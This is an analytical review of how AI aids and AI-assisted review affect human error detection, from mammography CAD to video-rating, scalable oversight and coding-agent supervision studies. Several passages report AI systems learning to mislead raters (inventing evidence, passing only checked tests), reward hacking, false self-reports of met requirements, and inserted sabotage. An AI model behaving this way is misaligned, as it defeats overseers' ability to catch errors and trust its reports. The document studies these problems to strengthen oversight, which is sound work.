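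Much of the harm came from readers becoming more reluctant to call patients back. When the software had marked only the wrong places, readers with and without CAD were about equally good at telling cancers from healthy tissue, as measured by d-prime. The main difference was that readers with CAD needed more evidence before they called a patient back. When the software had marked nothing, they needed even more evidence and were also worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers searched unmarked mammograms less thoroughly. Others may have noticed something odd and taken the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless, although the software was not designed to indicate that.

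Treating unmarked items as correct can be reasonable. Suppose one hand-over in ten is faulty, and an aid marks 90% of the faulty ones and 20% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 hand-overs, it leaves 10 faulty and 720 correct ones unmarked, so an unmarked hand-over has a 1.4% chance of being faulty. But people may not notice when an aid gets worse. Alberdi and colleagues' readers knew the software from the British trial, where it had missed about 30% of cancers, and nobody told them that it would now miss two-thirds. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it missed the same share as before. An aid for raters could get worse when a new video generator makes errors that the aid's developers have never seen.

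In earlier laboratory experiments described by Kunar (2022) in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, volunteers found more tumours when a computer-aided detection (CAD) mark was in the right place than when they had no CAD, but missed many more when the mark was wrong or absent. These gains and losses can cancel out. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report: CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, a second analysis of the British trial found both gains and losses, depending on the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case.

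The losses may be larger in everyday practice. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2015 study of 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 patients, which found no benefit from computer-aided detection (CAD) and a significant drop in sensitivity. Newer AI tools still have this problem. Inside Precision Medicine reports that AI suggestions can bias radiologists who read mammograms. In another experiment, wrong AI results led radiologists to make more errors than they would have without AI.

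### When an aid does more good than harm

Whether an aid raises the overall hit rate depends on the share of errors that it marks. If m is that share, a is the hit rate for marked errors, u is the hit rate for unmarked errors, and h is the hit rate without the aid, then the aid helps when:

m × a + (1 − m) × u > h

which is the same as:

m > (h − u)/(a − u)

In a hypothetical example, raters catch 60% of errors unaided. With the aid, they catch 95% of the errors it marks and 30% of those it doesn't. The aid then helps only if it marks more than 0.30/0.65, or about 46%, of all errors. Raters would catch 56% of errors overall if it marked 40% of them, and 82% if it marked 80%.

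The threshold depends heavily on how well people keep searching outside the marks:

| Hit rate for unmarked errors | Share of errors the aid must mark |
|---|---|
| 0% (the aid hides everything else) | 63% |
| 30% | 46% |
| 45% | 30% |
| 60% (as good as without the aid) | Any |

A meta-analysis by the FAA (2012) estimated, with large uncertainty, that automation improves people's performance once about 65% of its responses are correct. This figure is not directly comparable with the 46%, because a correct response can also mean staying silent when nothing is wrong. The FAA's conflict software passed the 65% mark when all such silences were counted as correct responses, but fell short when none were. In crowded scenes, counting these silences can make an aid look far better than it is. If one of the 45 pairs in the kitchen is faulty, an aid that never marks anything is right about 44 of them,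 or 98%.

### When the aid and the rater miss the same errors

The calculation so far treats all errors alike. Suppose instead that half the errors are easy, with an unaided hit rate of 90%, and half are hard, with an unaided hit rate of 30%. The average is still 60%. Raters catch 95% of marked errors of either kind, and relying on the aid halves their hit rate for unmarked ones, to 45% for easy errors and 15% for hard ones. An aid that marks half of all errors is above the 46% threshold, but the result depends on which half it marks:

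| Errors the aid marks | Easy errors caught | Hard errors caught | All errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the easy ones | 95% | 15% | 55% |
| Half of each | 70% | 55% | 62.5% |
| All the hard ones | 45% | 95% | 70% |

An aid that marks only errors that are easy to spot does more harm than good, because raters would have caught most of them anyway and the aid makes them search less carefully for the hard ones. Raters still have a fair chance of catching an easy error that the aid misses, but they will probably miss a hard one.

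Alberdi and colleagues' cases were close to this bad situation. Readers without CAD caught 90% of the cancers that the software had marked but only 46% of those in mammograms where it had marked nothing. In a study described in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, there was much less overlap between what the software missed and what the radiologist missed. CAD detected 40 of 49 lesions and the radiologist 41. Using CAD raised the number of cancers found by 19.5%, or eight, so the software had apparently marked all eight that the radiologist missed. However, the count might have left out cancers that both missed.

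AI aids for crowded videos may well tend to miss the same errors that people miss, because AI judges and people both have more trouble with interactions than with single objects. Such an aid might reliably mark a sixth finger, which most raters would have seen anyway, and overlook a cook who lets go of a cup too early.

### False marks in crowded scenes

Raters also have to check the marks that turn out to be wrong. In one study cited in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists rejected 97.4% of computer-aided detection (CAD) marks.

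An aid's marks become less reliable in crowded scenes because there are more correct pairs to mark by mistake. Suppose each clip has one faulty pair, and an aid marks faulty pairs 80% of the time and correct pairs 2% of the time. With ten entities, it makes about 0.9 false marks per clip, and 48% of its marks are right. With 20 entities, it makes 3.8 false marks, and only 17% are right. A rater would find the aid much less trustworthy in the larger scene, even though it judges each pair just as accurately.

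False alerts don't always lead people to ignore true ones. In a study of conflict alerts at working air traffic centres, 45% were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond. They often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared, so they were evidently watching for conflicts themselves. Raters who wait for highlights instead of looking for errors themselves would be less protected against the effects of false alerts.

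Willems and colleagues' controllers objected to some alerts. In some runs, the software also showed yellow alerts for pairs of aircraft that might come too close if they strayed from their predicted paths, and one controller said these extra alerts made the tool "totally useless". But several wanted a warning about aircraft that would pass just outside the legal limit. Raters may likewise want to see doubtful grasps, provided the aid separates them from clear errors and doesn't fill the screen with them.

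### Critiques in words

A highlight is enough only if the rater can recognise the error once they look at it, and Deng's participants often failed to. A box around a green shirt doesn't show that the shirt used to be blue. If a critique describes the change and gives the two moments to compare, the rater doesn't have to remember the colour. A critique can also identify both entities in a faulty hand-over and explain what went wrong, so critiques should help more than highlights with errors in how entities interact.

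A wrong critique may take longer to dismiss than a wrong highlight. To check a critique that a plate left the worktop too fast, for example, the rater has to go back through the whole chain of collisions. Critiques can also draw attention away from the output, as the verdicts on text fragments may have done in the study by Kim and colleagues.

A critique should also show where to look. In the radiology experiment that included wrong AI results, radiologists made fewer errors of both kinds when the AI outlined the suspicious region, perhaps because they could check its claim more easily.

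### Keeping raters searching

Having people judge first and see the marks afterwards can protect their own search. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to use computer-aided detection this way. Kunar tested this order with volunteers without medical training, who learned to spot tumours pasted into normal mammograms. They missed fewer tumours overall when they searched before seeing the marks than when the marks appeared with the image, and they raised no more false alarms.

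Making the marks optional reduced false alarms but increased missed tumours. In Kunar's other experiment, each volunteer judged 1,000 mammograms with automatic marks and 1,000 with marks they could request after a first judgment. A tenth of the images contained a tumour. Volunteers requested the marks only 34% of the time. With optional marks, they missed 32% of tumours, compared with 26% when the marks were automatic, but their false alarm rate was 17% instead of 30%.

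People who judge first may search less carefully if they expect the software to catch what they miss. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people looked at less of the image before the marks appeared than when they had no CAD. Using the earlier invented figures, suppose this lowers the hit rate of the first search from 60% to 50%, and raters then catch 95% of the errors that the aid marks. The aid would help if it marked more than 0.10/0.45, or about 22%, of errors, which is less than half the original threshold of 46%.

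Asking raters to look at the material before they see an aid's marks may not be enough. Alberdi and colleagues' readers were instructed to study the films in the normal way before looking at the marks, but they recorded only one decision, after seeing both. Kunar's volunteers who could choose whether to see the marks had to enter an answer first. A recorded first answer at least shows whether a rater later withdrew a correct report because the aid had marked nothing. But withdrawals are sometimes right. In the British trial, readers who were unsure about healthy patients when working without CAD tended to judge those patients more accurately with it. Developers could therefore keep both answers and ask a second rater about any error that the first rater reported and then withdrew.

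Warnings help if they are strong enough. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, telling people beforehand about the drawbacks of computer-aided detection (CAD) had no effect in the first experiment. A stronger warning with more forceful instructions reduced overreliance in the second experiment, and a third with rarer tumours had a similar result.

To find out whether raters still search the rest of a kitchen scene, developers would have to plant errors and report separate hit rates for those the aid marks and those it misses. Even with an overall hit rate of 82%, raters could be catching 95% of the marked errors and only 30% of the others.

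## Consequences for training on ratings and for scalable oversight

When raters overlook an error in a training video, their ratings don't train the generator to avoid it. If the faulty video also looks better than the one it is compared with, training can reinforce the error. Giving raters AI assistance doesn't remove this problem, because at some point a person still has to judge whether something is right.

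### How a faulty video wins

Suppose a rater compares two kitchen videos. One is flawless. The other has richer colours and smoother camera work, but a cup passes through a hand. The rater notices the error with probability d (a hit rate, not d-prime) and then picks the flawless video. A rater who doesn't notice it picks the better-looking video 70% of the time. The flawless video therefore wins with probability:

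P = d + 0.3 × (1 − d) = 0.3 + 0.7 × d

Most raters prefer the correct video only if d, the share who notice the error, is above 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Below that, most prefer the faulty video, even though every rater who notices the error rejects it.

Developers commonly train the reward model so that the difference between two videos' scores matches the log odds of winning, ln(P/(1 − P)). In the table, a positive difference steers the generator away from the error, while a negative difference steers it towards the better-looking video, which contains the error.

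| Hit rate (d) | Flawless video wins | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | +0.94 |
| 40% | 58% | +0.32 |
| 20% | 44% | −0.24 |
| 5% | 34% | −0.69 |

A gradual decline in how often raters catch errors can reverse what the generator learns. Suppose raters catch the error 60% of the time in a scene with two entities, and 5 percentage points less often with each entity added. With eight entities they catch it 30% of the time and on average still slightly favour the flawless video, but with nine they catch it 25% of the time and favour the faulty one.

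The threshold depends on how much looks matter. If raters who miss the error pick the better-looking video with probability q, the flawless video wins most comparisons only when:

d > 1 − 1/(2q)

The required hit rate is 17% when q is 60%, and 44% when q is 90%. If the two videos look equally good, q is 50% and any hit rate above zero is enough, so careless raters would still steer the generator the right way, but more slowly. However, better-looking videos may well contain more errors, since a lively kitchen full of cooks can impress raters more than an empty one and gives the generator more to get wrong.

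Reward models also generalise, so one that has learned from sparse scenes that cups should not pass through hands might lower the score of a crowded scene where a cup does, even if every rater missed it. But the model would have to detect the error among everything else in the scene, and in an experiment described below, reward models for still pictures had trouble detecting even obvious faults.

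### Why more raters may not help

Developers often collect several ratings of the same pair and use the majority choice. With a hit rate of 20%, raters choose the flawless video in 44% of single ratings, 41% of majority votes among three independent raters, and about 11% of those among 101. Voting makes the raters' overall preference clearer, but it can't correct that preference when it is wrong. With a hit rate of 40%, voting helps, and a majority of three raters chooses the flawless video 62% of the time, compared with 58% for a single rater.

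Asking raters to report errors works better than asking them to vote. If three raters each catch 20% of errors independently, together they catch about 49%, though their false alarms also add up. This gain depends on the raters missing different errors. If one error in five is obvious to everyone and nobody sees the other four, adding raters doesn't raise the share caught above 20%. Shared misses seem likely in crowded scenes, because people tend to look at the same things first, as they did in the flicker task.

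Ordinary disagreement does less harm, because raters who choose at random move the flawless video's share of wins closer to 50% but not past it. However, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of training methods, reports that inconsistent labels in video data lead reward models to learn superficial shortcuts.

### How training moves errors to where nobody looks

Suppose every clip from a generator contains one error. Half the errors are in the foreground, where raters notice 80% of them, and half are in the background, where they notice 10%, so raters notice 45% of the errors overall. The developer discards every clip in which a rater noticed the error and trains the generator to imitate the rest. Out of 1,000 clips, 100 with foreground errors and 450 with background errors remain. If the retrained generator makes errors in the same proportions as these remaining clips,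 82% of its errors are in the background, and raters notice only 23% of all errors. After a second round, they notice 13%, although they are as careful as before and the scenes are no more crowded.

A generator that can make flawless clips will also make more of them, since those always pass review. But the errors that remain will increasingly be the ones that raters miss. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about research written by AI agents in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They warn that training on human approval concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

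*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) found this effect in text. The researchers trained a small language model to answer questions about long passages, using a reward model that imitated human judgments. People who had three minutes to judge each answer accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after. These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both times, so harder questions don't explain the increase. The model had learned to defend its wrong answers better, for instance by picking out or inventing supporting evidence.

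A second model wrote programs. In a pilot, the student raters typically tried two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the programs were rarely more correct than before. The model made fewer of the common errors that people check for, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the students thought of. The models were small by today's standards, and the raters worked under time pressure. A rater who watches a ten-second clip once is under similar pressure.

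In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator in four ways, using a reward model based on human preferences, an object detector, a model that judges whether a picture matches its prompt, and a combination of the first two. All four versions still produced distorted objects, duplicated limbs and merged entities, such as a human body with a bear's head.

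The researchers then tested existing reward models on 202 pairs of pictures, one faulty and one clean. The model based on human preferences scored the clean picture higher in only 53% of pairs, and one that rates beauty did so in 42%. The object detector usually gave both pictures the same score. People had labelled the faults in these pairs, so the faults were visible to anyone looking for them. The experiment doesn't show whether the original raters overlooked such faults, or noticed them and the reward model failed to learn from their ratings.

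Hong and colleagues also built an extra reward by asking an AI model one question, whether the picture contained any unrealistic faults. They refined the wording with about 200 example pictures. This reward scored the clean picture higher in 80% of pairs. When they added it to the preference-based reward, the generator's realism score rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while its beauty score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. The preference-based reward alone had apparently made the generator's pictures more beautiful but less realistic, much as in the calculation with two videos.

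Training on the object detector or the prompt judge also led to simpler scenes built around one object. If video generators shifted to simpler scenes too, their errors would become easier to find, but the generators would get worse at making the crowded scenes people ask for.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a similar loop for AI agents. A tired overseer approves plans quickly, the developer treats approval as a sign of success, and the agent learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful checking even less likely. They present this as a risk and have not measured it. One remedy they propose is planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them.

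Developers who train on video ratings could also plant errors and record how often raters catch them (the hit rate), separately for scenes with two, five and ten entities. If scenes are so crowded that the hit rate is near or below the threshold, developers could leave out comparisons of those scenes or ask raters about specific errors in them. After each round of training, they would have to repeat the test with errors like those the new generator makes, or they would overestimate the hit rate. The test would also cover only the kinds of error that developers have thought of.

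### What scalable oversight asks of human judges

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI work that they could not judge well unaided. In debate, for example, two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a person may only need to judge the one step in dispute. In recursive reward modelling, AI models trained on human ratings help evaluate work that is harder to judge. Like the lists of questions about the kitchen, both methods are based on the hope that people can judge the parts even if they can't judge the whole.

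According to Bowkis and colleagues of the UK's AI Security Institute, current methods assume that one person can judge each part of a task clearly and correctly. They doubt this holds in the case that concerns them most, where AI agents do the research needed to decide whether the next AI model is safe. That research includes judging how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Experts disagree about such questions, and splitting them into smaller questions may not help.

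Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting helps whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true of safety research.

Their second objection is about combining the answers. Ten studies may each suggest that a model is safe, but they can all be wrong if they rely on the same mistaken assumption. Suppose ten checks would each miss a serious problem 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, all ten fail together about once in 170,000 cases. If there is also a 5% chance that a shared assumption is wrong and makes every check useless, all ten fail about once in 20 cases. Ten questions about a cup behind a cloud of steam have the same weakness, because the steam can cause errors in all ten answers.

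Bowkis and colleagues support this with reasoning and examples from the history of science, not with experiments on judges. They note that science usually corrects its mistakes over time, but they worry about decisions where the first mistake could be catastrophic. Most video errors are not catastrophic. A developer who later finds that cups still pass through hands can collect better ratings and retrain the generator.

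### Two trials of assisted judges

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well people judge an AI model's answers when they know it is usually but not always right. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer alone, then discussed the question with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. By design, the model's own answer was right for three of the four questions. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers.

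Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but people who accepted the model's answer every time would have scored 75%. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but reading the arguments did not significantly change how much people improved. The arguments did help when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

The results also show why checking can make things worse. If the model is right with probability A, and a person corrects a share h of its wrong answers but rejects a share f of its right ones, the person's accuracy is:

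A + (1 − A) × h − A × f

Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, so h was 37.5%. To score 71% overall, they must have rejected about 18% of the model's right answers (f), since 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.375 − 0.75 × 0.18 is about 0.71. Checking raises accuracy only if h is more than A/(1 − A) times f, where A is the model's accuracy. At 75% accuracy, h has to be more than three times f, and here it was only about twice. At 95%, it would have to be more than 19 times f. A judge who improves on a weak model can therefore lower a strong model's accuracy, even with the same h and f.

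Even the 37.5% overstates the participants' ability. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people got it to contradict itself or pieced the answer together by asking in different ways. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model whose mistakes are consistent with one another.

The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4. This is a form of decomposition, since each point was a smaller question, such as what one Lojban word means.

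The list did not help. People who had it got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. In the first of two groups of recruits, the list lowered accuracy slightly, from 74% to 72%. In the second group, which earned a bonus for each correct answer, it made no clear difference. Experts thought only about 40% of the list's points were likely to help a layperson, so a better list might have done more.

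Doing research also made participants more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who looks up four claims in a wrong answer and finds three of them true may be reassured. The same could happen to a rater who checks most of the hand-overs in a kitchen scene and finds those correct.

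Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also got 73% right. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 others. Another two of the ten scored 50% and 58%, so with such a small group it is hard to say whether the AI answers lowered good researchers' scores.

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment from 2022, people who talked to a language model did better on hard questions than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They suspect that participants relied on their own knowledge where they had some and accepted the model's answer where they didn't. This strategy would stop working once the model's knowledge covers everything its judges know.

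Experiments on debate have also found gains, but the people in the comparison groups heard from an AI model that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped people more than just seeing the answer that a leading model prefers. More recent gains are narrower. For example, in the study by Kim and colleagues, verdicts on text fragments helped people check the AI judge but not the texts themselves.

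### Overseeing a coding agent

For people who oversee a software agent, the entities are actions, files and other agents. These can interact badly, as when a change to one file breaks a function in another. People still have to work out how several entities affect one another, though the limits on visual tracking hardly apply because nothing moves across a screen.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the provided checks in two, and passed the checks despite a silent defect in the other two. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run their own tests and question the agent for as long as they liked.

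Programmers fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. The success rate was 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

An overseer's confidence in a piece of work is a poor reason to skip a second check. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants' average confidence in their solutions was 4.17 in the first round of tasks and 4.09 in the second, although the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. When they missed a defect, they still rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 79% of cases. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.1 for defects they fixed and 3.5 for those they missed. They also spent nearly twice as long on the defects they fixed.

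In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither the provided example nor a test with a cancelled charge would reveal the error, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants did best on this task, even though the error involved an interaction between two entries. Such errors are not always hard to find if people know which two things to test together.

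Dissanayake and colleagues traced what people did in each of the 71 tasks:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the checks provided | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested for a different error | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

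In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never saw anything that could have revealed the defect. In the second round, after seeing how their first three solutions had done, participants chose better tests and interpreted the results better, but they did not check more often.

A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the effect is real, planted errors spread throughout a session would help overseers more than a warning at the start.

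### Reading an agent's record of its work

An overseer often returns after an agent has finished and has to rely on a record of what it did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies at Microsoft, each with 12 participants, on how to present such records. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and lists each step with a description and screenshots.

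One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. Participants found the record long and repetitive. The important fact was also easy to overlook because it was something the agent had failed to find.

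The second study compared three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text that linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification that listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's approach had seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes the approach easy to see but can hide mistakes in how the agent carried it out.

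For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full record, with links from each requirement to the relevant step. Participants got 77% of their judgments right with the new design and 73% with the old one. With 48 judgments for each design, the difference is two answers. By the formula for planted-error tests, reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 1,700 judgments per design. Participants found errors faster with the new design, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence was higher, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 for the old design.

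The ticks next to the requirements may be one reason. The design showed a green tick whenever the agent reported that it had met a requirement, even if the report was wrong, so a participant who trusted a wrong tick repeated the agent's mistake. The same would happen to a rater who relied on a list of answers about a kitchen from an AI model that had also missed the cup passing through the hand.

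### Running several agents at once

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for developers who run several coding agents side by side. It helps developers plan tasks and their dependencies, records what each agent does and shows which agents are waiting for an answer. Sixteen developers worked on two small projects for 20 minutes each, one with the tool and one without. Each project had six tasks. Two of them changed the same file, and two others had to be done in order.

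With the tool, developers finished 5.7 tasks on average instead of 4.2, and 63% more per minute. The tool also raised their fan-out, with the largest number of agents they ran at once rising from 2.3 to 3.3. But they did not feel significantly more in control or significantly more successful at redirecting agents. The experiment also left out code review, so it can't show whether the share of the agents' errors they noticed rose or fell. If they spent less time on each agent's work, that share could have fallen even as they finished more tasks.

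Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted into their project. Even when monitoring software explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code. Many had barely reviewed it. Monitoring can direct reviewers to suspicious code, but they still have to examine it.

Agents that belong to different organisations are harder still to oversee. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that failures can arise from interactions that no single organisation's controls can reach. One company's overseer may see only one side of a faulty exchange, like a rater who sees one cook let go of the cup but can't see the cook who should catch it.

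### Limited capacity, missing knowledge and missing evidence

People can miss an agent's error because there is too much to follow, because they don't know enough to recognise it, or because nothing they see reveals it. In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) draw a related distinction for scientists who work with AI, between a lack of time and a lack of expertise, attention and mental capacity. They recommend that someone from the relevant field review any claim outside the researcher's own field.

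Limited capacity explains little of the result in the study of coding agents. Each task involved a single function and participants had no time limit, yet they failed to fix most of the silent defects. Usually they had not run a test that could expose the defect. Knowing which test to run takes skill, which would explain why advanced programmers did better. A complicated list of requirements may still have overloaded some people, but the researchers did not vary its length.

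Lack of knowledge is the more likely explanation for the results of the trials by Recchia and colleagues. Participants dealt with one question at a time, and those in the second study had 20 minutes for each. Someone who doesn't know the law of evidence can't easily tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one, however few arguments there are. Confirmation bias then made participants' research less useful.

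In the aquarium task, the agent never found the child's price, so the evidence was missing. The record did mention the estimate, though, and a shorter record might have made it easier to notice. Capacity probably matters most when people run several agents. Before the experiment with ParallelPilot, 11 of the 16 developers said parallel sessions were hard to track and that they sometimes missed changes in an agent's status. ParallelPilot did some of the tracking and helped the developers get more done.

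An experiment could separate the three causes by hiding the same defect in projects with two, five and ten interdependent files, and giving some participants the result of a test that exposes it. If everyone who sees the result catches the defect, whatever the size of the project, then those who missed it without the result lacked evidence. If only the experts who see the result catch it, the non-experts lacked knowledge. If even experts who see the result miss the defect more often as the number of files grows, the likely cause is capacity.

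Dashboards and shorter records can reduce an overseer's load, but they don't replace missing tests. For instance, when two agents edit the same file, each edit may pass its own checks but fail when combined with the other. Testing the combined result can expose this without anyone having to imagine how the edits interact, provided someone thinks to run the test.
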